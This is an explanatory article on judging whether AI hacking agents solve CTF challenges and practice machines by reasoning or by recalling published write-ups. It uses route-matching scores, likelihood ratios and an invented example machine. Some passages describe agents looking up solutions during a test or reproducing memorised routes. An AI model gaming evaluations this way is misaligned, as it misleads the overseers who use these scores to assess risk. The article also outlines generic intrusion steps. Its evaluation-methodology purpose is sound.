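# Matching AI agents' intrusion routes to published solutions as a sign of contamination

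## Published solutions and what an agent may remember of them

Evaluators test the hacking skill of AI agents mostly on puzzles from security competitions and on machines built to be broken into. Many of these targets have public solutions. The language models inside the agents train on text from across the web, so an agent that breaks into such a target may be repeating a solution from its training data. Researchers call this overlap between training and test material contamination. One possible sign of it is that the agent takes the same route as a published solution. A route that appears in no published solution looks more like the agent's own work.

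### Challenges, machines and attempts

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, teams attack deliberately vulnerable software, or examine files and recordings, to find a flag, a secret string that they submit to solve the challenge. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) dates the format to the 1993 DEFCON hacker convention. The two main forms are attack-and-defence, in which teams defend their own systems while attacking everyone else's, and Jeopardy, in which they solve separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography, web security, forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) notes that the Jeopardy form is easier to score but less realistic. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) counted 192 online competitions between January and August 2025 on CTFtime, a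 site that tracks them.

A vulnerable machine is a complete computer system, usually running several network services, in which its maker has planted layers of weaknesses. The attacker starts outside with no account and works inwards until they control the system. VulnHub distributes such machines as files that anyone can download and keep. Hack The Box runs its machines in its own cloud and, as Happe and Cito note, does not publish the instructions for building them. A machine takes more steps than a single puzzle, so two attackers usually have more room to take different routes.

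An agent attempts either kind of target through a loop, which *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) formalizes. At step $t$ the model reads its memory $m_t$ and produces a response containing an action $a_t$, typically a command for a Linux terminal. The surrounding software runs the command in the environment and returns an observation $o_t$, such as a file's contents or an error message. The observation goes into memory, and the loop repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. A program then compares the answer with the stored flag. In the framework of Shao and colleagues, the opening prompt gives the model the challenge's name, category, point value, description and list of files. This matters for contamination because the name can be enough for a model to recall what it has retained about that challenge.

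The agent's trace is the ordered record of its actions and the responses to them, $(a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), \dots$, including mistyped commands and hours of fruitless work on a service. The route is the ordered sequence of weaknesses and footholds by which the agent reached the goal, which an analyst extracts from the trace by removing the failed attempts. In one task that Zhang and colleagues describe, a one-time password protects a login page. The source files expose a username and password, and a flaw in how the program compares values lets an attacker bypass the one-time code. The route is to find the credentials, bypass the code and read the flag, while a trace of the same attempt might run to dozens of commands.

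Three benchmarks built from public competition material recur in the literature. InterCode-CTF has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. Yang et al. (2023) collected and checked these tasks by hand in *Language Agents as Hackers*. NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of CSAW, New York University's annual student competition. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Its makers chose recent contests to reduce the chance that models had trained on the answers.

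### Why solutions become public

A write-up, or walkthrough, is a published account of how somebody solved a challenge or machine. Competitors hold their write-ups back during a live contest to avoid spoiling it, but usually publish them soon after it ends. The security firm Synacktiv came second in a Hack The Box contest that ran from 23 to 25 July 2021, and published its solutions on 2 August in *HTB Business CTF Write-ups* (André, Amic and colleagues, 2021). Organisers publish write-ups too, and Zhang and colleagues thank the four competitions behind Cybench for releasing detailed ones with their challenges.

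Practice machines have no closing date, but Hack The Box gives its machines one by retiring them. Gordon's *Streaming / Writeups / Walkthrough Guidelines* sets out the company's rule: users may publish solutions for retired machines and challenges and for a few beginner items, and publishing any others breaks the terms of service. Users may not always follow this rule. In the forum post *Live machines' writeups were not published at Internet before*, one user complains of finding detailed solutions to machines that were still active. This is thin evidence, but it is enough that a retirement date can't be taken as a guarantee that no solutions circulated earlier.

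People write these accounts to show their skill and to teach. Royal Holloway's *Hack the Box Writeups*, a project begun in 2020, revisits old notes on past machines to explain to beginners why each exploit works. The Hack The Box forum's *Writeup Guidelines* call for a heading for every phase and step, and for all commands to be set apart as code. A write-up in that format is already close to a route, because someone has removed most of the wrong turns and put the remaining steps in order. That makes it convenient for an analyst to compare with a run, and equally convenient as training text.

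Besides write-ups, a benchmark's own files can make solutions public. Zhang and colleagues added a working solution script to every Cybench task, to prove that each can be solved, and released the benchmark's code and data openly. In NYU CTF Bench, each challenge has a metadata file that includes the real flag. The agent does not see that field during a run, but the dataset is open source, so web crawlers can read the flag.

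### Four sources of a correct flag

A correct submission shows only that the agent had the right string. The agent could have obtained it in at least four ways, and the login task above can illustrate all of them.

The agent may work out the solution. It reads the login code, notices that the comparison behaves oddly for certain kinds of input, tries one, and gets in.

The agent may instead apply general knowledge of techniques. It has learned from manuals and tutorials that programs in this language often compare values too loosely, so it checks for that weakness early, as it would on any site of the type. In practice this overlaps with the first case, because nobody works out an attack from nothing. Human training relies on such knowledge too. Happe and Cito cite research showing that people apply patterns from CTF exercises to real assignments, and an agent that does the same has a skill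 worth measuring.

Target recall means using a remembered solution to the same target. The agent goes to the flawed comparison because its training data included an account of this challenge, and it might not have looked there otherwise.

In run-time lookup, the agent finds the solution during the evaluation, either on the web or in files left in the test environment. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called this "solution contamination" in a November 2025 post and distinguished it from training-data contamination. The distinction matters in practice because lookup, unlike target recall, can spoil a test that is newer than the model. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction, but they call retrieving an existing solution during a run "cheating" and use "contamination" only for memorization in training.

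Two of the boundaries are awkward. The one around lookup depends on what the agent searches for. Lee and colleagues observe that human competitors routinely look up vulnerability classes and related cases, and an agent that reads about a technique online is doing ordinary work. Under CAISI's criterion, lookup becomes a problem when the agent reaches information that would not be available in the realistic setting the test is meant to imitate. An agent may therefore read a tutorial on login flaws but not a walkthrough of the login page it is attacking. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised simulated attack), describes some agents that come with a library of write-ups their designers compiled in advance. If that library contains the target's own solution, consulting it is also lookup, even without a web connection.

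Technique knowledge is harder to separate from target recall, since both come from training and often from the same document. Write-ups contain a lot of general knowledge. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) extracted nearly 2,000 distinct points of knowledge from 1,086 write-ups and turned them into 3,992 test questions. A model trained on those write-ups could have learned the techniques, the solutions to specific challenges, or some of each. A write-up in the training data therefore discredits a solve only if the agent used the part specific to that target.

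An agent may also get the flag by guessing the string or by reading it from a place where the designer failed to hide it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sorts runs into categories that include both. These cases show that the challenge was badly built or the agent was lucky, and comparing them with write-ups adds little.

### Remembering the flag and remembering the route

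Target recall takes two forms, which leave very different evidence. In flag recall, the model remembers the secret string and submits it. It can do this without touching the target, so the trace may show no break-in, which makes flag recall fairly easy to look for. *Reveree* (2026), a study of agents that reverse-engineer software, reports that the earlier EnIGMA project searched for runs in which the agent submitted the flag in a single step or without any analysis.

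An agent that recalls only the route still has to find the service, send the right request, repair whatever fails because a software version or an address has changed, and read the flag off the target. Its trace therefore contains every step of a real attack. Milner and colleagues count a solve as genuine if the flag came from the target after a first real act of exploitation, so a run that follows a remembered walkthrough from beginning to end qualifies. This is consistent with the rule's purpose, which is to establish whether an attack took place. The trace of a single run may hold no direct evidence of where the idea for the attack came from.

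Remembering a published route reduces how much an agent has to search. The hardest task in Cybench took the first human team 24 hours and 54 minutes to solve, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its difficulty to several cryptographic insights that a solver has to combine. A model that remembers those insights from a write-up can skip most of the search and move on to execution. It may also remember much less than a full route, perhaps only which of five services is vulnerable or which file to examine more closely. Such partial recall is probably common, though nobody has measured how common, and even a small hint helps a great deal on a machine with many plausible openings.

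### The inference and its purpose

Since route recall leaves a complete trace, an analyst needs something outside the run to detect it, and write-ups are the obvious source for comparison. A documented route is one that at least one write-up described publicly before the run. A target's reference set is all the documented routes that an analyst can collect for it, and a working route that appears in none of the collected write-ups is undocumented. An exact match with a documented route suggests recall, while a route that differs from every documented one suggests reasoning.

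Some steps in an intrusion are forced, meaning that every working route must contain them, so an agent's agreement with a published solution on those steps is not evidence that it remembers the solution. If the flawed comparison is the only way past the one-time code, every successful agent will exploit it, whatever it remembers. Agreement is informative where the agent had a free choice, with several options that would have worked or looked equally promising. The analyst can run the agent many times to get a route distribution, the share of runs that takes each route, and compare it with the distribution on a control target, a comparable system whose solution the agent cannot have seen.

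Checking for contamination matters because people use the scores to assess risk. Zhang and colleagues built Cybench to inform policymakers and model developers about the risks of hacking agents, and both the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI have used CTF challenges for risk assessment. These users want to know what an agent would do to an unfamiliar system with no published walkthrough, such as a company's own network. A score earned by recall overstates that ability. Peng and colleagues consider it difficult to distinguish attack reasoning from large-scale memory matching with current evaluation methods, and CHECKMATE, a framework they review, excludes Hack The Box machines because so many have public write-ups. However, an evaluator who treats every textbook route as memorized will discount skilled agents and understate the danger.

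No published study appears to have collected the write-ups for a set of targets, compared agents' routes with them, and checked whether agreement identifies the runs that depended on memory. Milner and colleagues come closest by auditing where each flag came from, but they work without reference solutions. Other researchers do score traces against expert write-ups, as *Reveree* notes of a system called CTFJudge, but they use the comparison to award partial credit. Evidence for or against route matching therefore has to come from studies designed to measure something else.

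## Comparing a run with the published routes

Millrace is a practice machine invented here to illustrate the comparison. It runs a small company's website and a remote-login service, and the flag sits in a file that only the administrator can read. Its maker left three ways to reach that file.

Route A begins with a backup copy of the website accidentally left on the server. The backup contains a database password, which an employee also uses for remote login. After logging in, the attacker finds a scheduled task that runs a script with administrator rights, and any user can edit that script. Route B begins with an upload form that accepts files it should refuse. The attacker uses the form to gain access as the web server's own account, then exploits the same scheduled task. Route C uses a management page that still has its default password. The page can run commands as administrator, so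 route C doesn't need the task. Four people have published write-ups of Millrace, and all of them describe route A.

### Turning write-ups and traces into coded steps

The analyst starts by collecting every write-up they can find, including videos, code repositories and benchmark solution files, and noting when each became public. The dates help separate target recall from run-time lookup, since a model cannot have trained on a write-up that appeared after its training data ended.

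Each write-up then becomes a sequence of coded steps. A code should name a result, such as holding a working password, and leave out the tool that produced it. Happe and Cito recommend defining sub-tasks by result because tools change. If a reference step names an older command and a newer model uses its replacement, the comparison may miss a step that the agent did complete. Coded by result, the routes through Millrace look like this:

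| Step | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S: lists the machine's services | S | S |
| 2 | W: finds pages and files the website does not link to | W | W |
| 3 | G: gets the backup file | U: identifies the upload form as a way in | M: identifies the management page as a way in |
| 4 | P: extracts the password | V: places a program on the server | D: logs in with the default password |
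| 5 | L: logs in as the employee | R: runs the program and gains a foothold | K: runs a command as administrator |
| 6 | T: finds the scheduled task | T | F: reads the flag |
| 7 | X: takes control through the task | X | |
| 8 | F: reads the flag | F | |

Route A is therefore SWGPLTXF, route B is SWUVRTXF and route C is SWMDKF. The reference set contains only route A, because no write-up covers routes B and C.

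The analyst codes the agent's trace with the same list. It is safer to settle the list before reading any traces, since an analyst who already knows what the agent did may divide the steps in a way that makes the run fit the route. Suppose an agent takes route A and its trace has 20 coded steps, eight of which are the steps of the route. In the other twelve, the agent guesses passwords, tests a flaw that the web server's maker has already fixed, and searches empty directories.

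To remove those dead ends, the analyst can work backwards from the flag and keep a step only if a later step needed its result. The agent could read the flag because it had administrator control, which it got by editing the script. It could edit the script because it had logged in as the employee. None of these steps needed the password guesses, so the analyst removes them. Some cases need judgement, because a failed login may produce an error message that reveals a valid username. If the agent used that name later, the failed login belongs to the route. The removed steps are worth keeping on file because they may help to show whether the agent already knew the route.

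The last step is to align the two sequences, pairing as many identical codes as possible without changing the order of either. Routes A and B pair on S and W at the start and on T, X and F at the end, with three unpaired steps in each route in between. Each documented step can pair with at most one step of the run. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to score agents' vulnerability reports against lists of known flaws. A language model proposes several possible matches for each report, and an algorithm then picks a one-to-one assignment, so an agent that reports one flaw three times gets credit for it once. This method ignores the order in which the agent found the flaws, which a comparison of routes has to preserve.

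### Three scores

Let $r$ be the route that the agent took and $q$ a documented route, with $|r|$ and $|q|$ steps. The strictest score is exact match:

$$\text{exact}(r,q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r=q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Normalized edit distance counts the fewest single-step insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, written $\text{lev}(r,q)$, and divides by the length of the longer one:

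$$\text{dist}(r,q)=\frac{\text{lev}(r,q)}{\max(|r|,|q|)}.$$

It runs from 0 for identical routes to 1 for routes with nothing in common. The same measure can compare two runs with each other. The share of documented steps taken in order, or coverage for short, uses the longest sequence of codes that appears in both routes in the same order, $\text{lcs}(r,q)$:

$$\text{cov}(r,q)=\frac{\text{lcs}(r,q)}{|q|}.$$

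If the reference set holds several routes, the analyst scores the run against each and reports the closest match. The table below gives scores for one run of each Millrace route against the write-ups' route A. It also includes two variants of the route A run. In one, the agent searched the website before it listed the services, and in the other, the analyst forgot to remove the twelve dead ends.

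| Run | Exact match | Edit distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Route A, first two steps swapped | 0 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| Route A, dead ends left in | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Route B | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Route C | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

The harmless swap scores zero on exact match, the same as route C, because exact match treats an attack as a single line of steps. Happe and Cito point out that real attacks look more like graphs, with branches that an attacker can follow in parallel, and they recommend recording what each sub-task requires and what it makes possible. An analyst can then accept any order that respects those dependencies, so the swapped run counts as an exact match.

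Edit distance increases when a run includes dead ends. The route A run scores 0.60 with its dead ends left in, almost as far from the write-ups as route C and further than route B. Coverage has the opposite weakness, because it ignores everything the agent did besides the documented steps. An agent that tried every possible attack on Millrace would cover the whole write-up even if it knew nothing beforehand.

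Edit distance and coverage can both make a new route look like a published one, because they count forced steps as matches. In Route B, the agent got in by a method that no write-up mentions, yet it covered five of the eight documented steps. Three of those five are forced steps (the service scan, the website search and the reading of the flag), so the alignment itself is more useful to an analyst than a single number.

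### How existing benchmarks build their references

Researchers have been breaking walkthroughs into lists of steps since at least 2023, mostly because early agents rarely finished a machine and a pass-or-fail score didn't show their partial progress. In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) divided the standard walkthroughs of 13 machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub into 182 sub-tasks. Each sub-task was either a step named in a US government guide to security testing, such as network discovery, or the exploitation of one weakness from a public catalogue of software flaws. Three certified penetration testers then attacked the machines independently and wrote their own walkthroughs. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports tests of a successor system on the same 13 machines, with 9 to 22 sub-tasks each.

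Deng and colleagues adjusted their sub-tasks after the testers had finished, because some machines had more than one valid solution. But when they analysed the models' behaviour, they classed what GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard attempted outside the standard walkthrough as unnecessary. The most common of these attempts were brute-force password guessing (235 attempts), exploiting known vulnerabilities (81) and SQL injection, an attack on a website's database (51). Most were probably dead ends, as Deng and colleagues assume, but some could have been the start of a different working route, and a count of departures does not separate the two. An analyst of contamination would need to separate them, because a dead end is dropped from the route, while a step towards a different solution makes the route undocumented.

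In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) followed the same plan with public material. They chose 13 VulnHub machines, found three public walkthroughs for each, and carried out the steps themselves to confirm that they worked. They count 152 sub-tasks, although Happe and Cito's review gives 162. Each sub-task has an expected outcome and some example commands, but a model can pass without using those commands.

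Where the walkthroughs offered several ways to do something, Isozaki and colleagues kept the one with the fewest sub-steps. In their example, an attacker can gain higher privileges by finding and running an existing program, which takes two sub-steps, or by finding a writable directory, uploading a program that connects back to the attacker, and running it, which takes three. The benchmark keeps the two-step version. This is reasonable for measuring progress, and the researchers tried to draw task boundaries that would suit any method. But a model may have memorized the longer version, so a reference set for detecting contamination has to include every documented route.

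The testing procedure also complicates the comparison. When a model failed a sub-task after its allotted attempts, usually five, the testers gave it the command and the expected outcome and moved on to the next sub-task. This let them test the models on every kind of task, but it also returned the run to the chosen path after each failure, so agreement between the run and the walkthrough partly reflects the testers' help. Traces from such a protocol are a poor source for route comparison, even though the benchmark's references are among the most carefully checked.

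*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepRed, a benchmark that tests agents with no human in the loop. It gives an agent an attacking computer and ten target machines from HackMyVM, another site that distributes practice machines. The researchers divided each target's public write-up into pass-or-fail checkpoints, such as recovering credentials or obtaining a first shell (a command prompt on the target). A run's score is the number of checkpoints it passes, regardless of which tools the agent uses. This resembles coverage, except that the checkpoints don't have to be passed in order.

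Al-Kaswan and colleagues state that each of their ten targets has a single solution path. For targets with several paths, they advise a separate checkpoint sequence for each, which is also the right design for a reference set. They report seeing no alternative solutions when they read traces by hand, but this is limited evidence because their agents seldom got far. The best model completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and in preliminary testing no agent captured the final flag on any of the ten machines. A trace can reveal alternatives only for the steps the agent reached.

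### CTFJudge and two readings of closeness

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) makes the most elaborate comparison with write-ups. Its team, which overlaps with the one behind NYU CTF Bench, selected 50 challenges from that benchmark and used a system called CTFJudge to grade agents' attempts against one expert write-up per challenge. One language model instance breaks the write-up into numbered steps with their actions and commands. Another does the same for the agent's trace, including the agent's plans and what it found at each stage. A third compares the two summaries and grades the attempt on six factors: vulnerability understanding, reconnaissance thoroughness, exploitation methodology, technical accuracy, efficiency of approach and adaptability.

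The grades combine into the CTF Competency Index. With $T$ as the summary of the agent's trace and $G$ as the summary of the write-up,

$$\text{CCI}(T,G)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,F_i(T,G),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1.$$

Here $F_i$ is the grade on factor $i$, between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. Shao and colleagues use six factors with equal weights, so the index is the plain average of the six grades.

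Three of their cases show how the index works. In a 2020 challenge called slithery, the solver has to escape from a restricted Python environment that blocks certain words. The expert inspected the filter, noticed that an encoding function was still available, built an encoded command and ran it. An agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet planned the same attack with the same components and received 1.0 on all six factors. Another agent had to turn a file of numbers into a QR code and scan it. It produced the image but had no working scanner and never got the flag. It still received 0.75 on every factor. The third agent never noticed the chess puzzle concealed in the program it faced, and received 0.0 on every factor.

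The slithery result also shows how the index differs from a route score. CTFJudge summarized the expert solution in four stages and the agent's attempt in two, and the agent had probed the running challenge as well as reading its code. Exact matching of those summaries would have given a score of zero, but the attempt got full marks on the index because the judge graded how similar the ideas were and how good the work was. At least two of the index's factors, efficiency and adaptability, have little to do with which route the agent took. The index score for route C on Millrace is hard to predict. The agent exploited a different flaw from the one in the write-up and needed fewer steps, so a judge might mark it down for vulnerability understanding and up for efficiency.

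Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 of the 50 challenges and also had the highest index, averaging between 77.5 and 84.5 out of 100 on the separate factors. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 24, but Pro had the higher index. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that Pro reasoned in a more structured, human-like way, while Flash worked less systematically. More generally, they treat closeness to an expert's write-up as a sign of competence.

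An analyst looking for contamination would take the same closeness as a warning. The challenges date from 2017 to 2023, so models tested in 2025 may well have seen their solutions in training. On this reading, the run with the perfect score on slithery deserves a closer look, and Pro's higher index could mean that Pro relied more on remembered solutions while Flash found more of its own. The index can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that has memorized a write-up and a model that reasons as its author did will both produce a trace that resembles the write-up.

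Separate results for each factor do not settle whether an agent remembered a published solution. Shao and colleagues found that exploitation methodology, efficiency and adaptability fell sharply on failed runs, while reconnaissance and vulnerability understanding hardly changed. Agents often gathered the right information and described the flaw much as the expert did, then failed to exploit it. This pattern would fit an agent that remembered which flaw to look for but not how to use it, but it would also fit one with good textbook knowledge and poor execution.

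A developer who uses the index to improve an agent could easily raise the agent's score by training its model on the write-ups, and the index would record this as greater competence. To rule out this explanation for a higher score, the developer needs evidence from outside the index, such as results on control targets.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

A missing write-up makes a documented route look undocumented. Suppose a fifth person published a video solving Millrace by route C, and the analyst overlooked it. Once the analyst adds the video to the reference set, the route C run goes from a distance of 0.625 to an exact match. Isozaki and colleagues acknowledge that they assume their three walkthroughs cover every way into a machine, and that new exploits may make this false. On larger targets, the assumption is false even without new exploits. Happe and Cito describe a training network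 of five Windows servers that has dozens of potential attack paths and no authoritative account of them all.

Conde and colleagues met the same problem with lists of vulnerabilities. A real flaw missing from the list would be counted as a false positive, so they recommend that experts periodically review unmatched findings, add the real ones to the list and rescore old runs. Similarly, when a run's route appears undocumented, evaluators can search again for the particular weakness the agent used. Any write-up they find must still predate the run. The search should also cover research releases. For example, Al-Kaswan and colleagues published DeepRed's scoring definitions and evaluation logs, which describe parts of the solutions to ten machines and are available to anyone who trains a model.

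Even a write-up that the analyst has found may be incomplete. Al-Kaswan and colleagues warn that authors skip intermediate reasoning, merge several actions into one sentence, or describe only one of several workable paths. If every Millrace write-up went straight from the backup file to the login without mentioning the password, the documented route would have seven codes. An agent that followed it perfectly would then fail the exact match by one step. The analyst can find the missing steps by carrying out each write-up on the machine, as Isozaki and colleagues did.

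The level of detail in the codes can change the result as much as the agent's behaviour can. If the analyst codes Millrace in broad phases, with one code each for getting in through the website, gaining administrator control and reading the flag, all three routes are identical and every successful run is an exact match. Deng and colleagues' 26 categories of sub-task, designed for comparing performance across machines, could cause some of the same problem. Web enumeration, the search of a website for pages and weaknesses, accounts for 18 of their 182 sub-tasks, and on Millrace this one category would cover finding the backup, the upload form and the management page.

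Codes that are too fine cause the reverse error. Suppose each code includes the tool, and an agent follows route A but uses a different tool from the write-up's in three of the eight steps. Its edit distance is 0.375, the same as route B's, although only the agent's route is a copy of the published plan. Uneven detail also distorts the scores. If the analyst splits the two codes for the scheduled task into six, route A has twelve codes. Route B shares nine of them, so its coverage rises from 0.625 to 0.75.

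Conde and colleagues describe two kinds of error in their own reference lists. An entry that is too generic matches any flaw of the same class, and one that is too specific fails to match when an agent finds the right flaw by another path. They suggest looking for entries that repeatedly match different findings, a sign that the entries are too vague. No formula gives the right level of detail for routes, but an analyst can code the same runs at two levels of detail and report whether the conclusion holds at both.

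Somebody also has to decide whether a passage in a trace counts as a given step. Trained people agree fairly well on this. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had four raters label 60 DeepRed traces, with two raters on each trace. The mean Cohen's kappa between pairs was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each trace took several hours to label at first and just under one hour later, which makes it appealing to use a language model instead.

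Agreement between model judges and human raters ranged from good to worse than chance. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tried twelve combinations of a model that summarised the trace and a model that judged the summary. The best combination, with Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, reached a kappa of 0.72 against the human raters, close to the agreement between the humans themselves. The same judge scored only 0.38 with summaries from GPT 4.1 Nano and −0.26 with summaries from Grok 4.1 Fast, on which the other three judges also scored below zero. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a weak summary can remove or distort technical evidence before it reaches the judge. Shao and colleagues report no comparison with human grades for CTFJudge, which has the same two-stage design. Their paper names the judge as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one place and Claude 3 Sonnet in another.

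Small labelling errors add up when the score is an exact match. If a judge labels each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it labels all eight steps of route A correctly in $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$ of runs, so about a third of the true exact matches would be missed. Edit distance and coverage are less affected, because one wrong label in eight changes either of them by 0.125.

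False matches are harder to notice than missed ones. A judge that can see the write-up may fill a gap in the trace with what the write-up suggests happened. Withholding the write-up may not fully prevent this, because the judge may have seen it in training. A cautious analyst would have one person or model code the trace without the write-up, use a program to compare the codes, and check by hand every run that the program reports as an exact match.

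## How much an exact match proves

Suppose an agent reaches the flag on Millrace by route A, the only route in the four write-ups. The match is suspicious only to the extent that an agent with no memory of those write-ups would be likely to take another route. A likelihood ratio measures this.

### The likelihood ratio

Let $M$ stand for the match. Let $R$ stand for the case in which the agent used a remembered solution to this target, and $N$ for the case in which it relied on reasoning and general knowledge of techniques. The ratio is

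$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(M\mid R)}{P(M\mid N)}.$$

Both probabilities concern runs that captured the flag, because only those have a complete route to compare. The analyst also needs a prior, an estimate made before looking at the route of how likely a successful run is to rest on recall. Bayes' rule combines the two as odds:

$$\frac{P(R\mid M)}{P(N\mid M)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(N)}\times\text{LR}.$$

If the match consists of several independent steps, each step has its own ratio and the overall ratio is their product.

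A forced step has a likelihood ratio of 1, because every successful agent takes it whether or not it has seen the write-ups. More forced steps make a match longer but don't change the odds of contamination. If a challenge has only one working route, every step is forced, and an exact match is not evidence of contamination. DeepRed describes all ten of its machines as having a single working route.

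The solve itself may be some evidence of contamination, since agents that know a solution succeed more often. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-DOJO*, gave models write-ups as hints after removing the flags. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solve rate rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, although only 150 of the 658 challenges had a matching write-up. The prior probability of contamination, estimated before comparing routes, should account for this effect. Recall could explain a larger share of the solves on a challenge that few agents solve unaided.

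### Four free choices on route A

At four points in Route A, an agent without the write-ups could reasonably try any of three options first. Each row lists the documented option first.

| Step | The choice | Options |
|---|---|---|
| G | Which opening on the website to pursue | Backup file, upload form, management page |
| P | Where to look first in the backup | Settings files, program code, customer records |
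| L | Where to try the password first | Remote login, database, management page |
| T | What to check first for administrator control | Scheduled tasks, programs with special rights, saved passwords |

Once the agent has found the task (T), the obvious next move is to take control through it, which is the remaining step, X. So X also has a ratio of about 1.

Assume that an agent without the write-ups has no preference and starts with the documented option a third of the time. An agent that remembers a write-up does so with probability 0.9, because its memory may be patchy. Each choice then has a ratio of $0.9/(1/3)=2.7$, and the four together give $2.7^4\approx 53$. With a prior of 2%, the odds are

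$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times 53\approx 1.08,$$

which is a probability of about 52%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for intrusions. A low prior is defensible, given that human reviewers in the study by Milner and colleagues judged only 9 of 1,056 recovered flags to be recalled, but remembered routes may be more common than remembered flags.

The ratio of 53 applies only to an agent that tried the documented option first at all four points. The exact-match score can't show whether it did, because the analyst removes dead ends before comparing routes. On Millrace, the alternatives at P, L and T all fail, so an agent that tries one of them and corrects itself has the same cleaned route as an agent that knew where to go. Only the choice at G has alternatives that work, so an exact match between cleaned routes has a ratio of 2.7 and raises the probability from 2% to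 about 5%.

The rest of the evidence comes from the agent's dead ends. If the agent first tried another option at one of the four points, the ratio for that choice is $0.1/(2/3)=0.15$, which lowers the total from 53 to about 3 and the probability from 52% to 6%.

### Habits and linked choices

Assuming that the options are equally likely can overstate how much a match proves. An agent may habitually look for leftover backups and try every password on the remote login, whether or not it has seen a write-up. Agents do seem to have such habits. Milner and colleagues cite a benchmark in which each of five agents kept to a narrow set of attacks whatever prompt it received. If habit alone leads the agent to the documented option 80% of the time, each ratio is $0.9/0.8=1.125$ and the four together give about 1.6, which raises the 2% prior to only about 3%. An analyst would then need 59 matching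 choices to reach 95%, compared with seven when the options are equally likely.

The write-ups may give some evidence about which assumption is nearer the truth. In all four Millrace write-ups, the attack starts with the backup file. If the authors worked independently and the three openings were equally attractive, all four would choose the same one only once in 27 times. More likely, most attackers notice the backup first, and an agent would too. The authors may also have read each other's accounts, in which case four write-ups are little better evidence of attackers' preferences than one.

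Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the choices are independent. Suppose the agent simply looks for passwords wherever it can. This one habit could lead it to the backup, then to the settings files, then to the remote login. In general, the probability of several matches is

$$P(m_1,\dots,m_4\mid N)=P(m_1\mid N)\,P(m_2\mid m_1,N)\cdots P(m_4\mid m_1,m_2,m_3,N),$$

where $m_i$ is a match at choice $i$. If the first match raises the chance of each later one from a third to 70%, a reasoning agent matches all four about 11% of the time, and the ratio falls from 53 to 5.7. In the extreme case, the first choice settles the others for both kinds of agent, and four matches are worth no more than one.

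Dependence between choices can also strengthen the case for recall, because an agent that remembers one step of a write-up probably remembers others. If such an agent matches all four choices with probability 0.9, while a reasoning agent's choices remain independent, the likelihood ratio is 73 and the 2% prior becomes 60%. An analyst therefore can't correct for dependence by discounting every match by a fixed amount.

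The prior matters as much as these assumptions. The table gives, for three priors, the probability that an agent that matched the write-ups was recalling them.

| Assumption | Ratio | Prior 2% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is forced | 1 | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| Habit favours the documented option 80% of the time | 1.6 | 3% | 29% | 62% |
| The first choice settles the rest | 2.7 | 5% | 40% | 73% |
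| One match makes the next more likely | 5.7 | 10% | 59% | 85% |
| Four independent choices with equal options | 53 | 52% | 93% | 98% |

A larger reference set also makes a match weaker evidence of contamination. If write-ups covered all three routes through Millrace, every agent that succeeded by one of them would match a write-up, whether or not it remembered one. The analyst would then have to check whether the agent favoured one documented route over another for no evident reason.

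### Arbitrary details

Sensible steps make weak evidence because a competent agent has its own reasons for taking them. An arbitrary detail gives it no such reason. Suppose one of the Millrace write-ups contains four oddities:

- The author wrongly states that the scheduled task runs every ten minutes, when it runs every minute.
- The author needlessly converts the backup to another format before opening it.
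- The author saves a copy of the flag in a file called teacup.txt.
- The commands contain the network address of the author's own computer, which appears nowhere on Millrace.

An agent that waits ten minutes for the task or names its file teacup.txt had no reason in Millrace to do so. Suppose an agent with no memory of the write-up would choose that file name once in 10,000 runs, and an agent following the write-up from memory would reproduce it in only 5% of runs, since it doesn't need that name. The ratio is $0.05/0.0001=500$, almost ten times the combined ratio for the four sensible choices, and it raises the 2% prior to 91%.

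A copied detail such as the name can come close to proving contamination, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. Most agents that remember the write-up would leave the name out, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 and lowers the probability of contamination from 2% to 1.9%.

Coding steps by result discards this kind of evidence. The code F records that the agent read the flag, but not the name of the file the agent saved. An analyst who wants such details has to list them separately while coding the write-ups, and should finish the list before reading any traces, because someone who searches a trace for any coincidence will probably find one. With 200 possible details, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in an uncontaminated run, at least one appears in about 18% of such runs.

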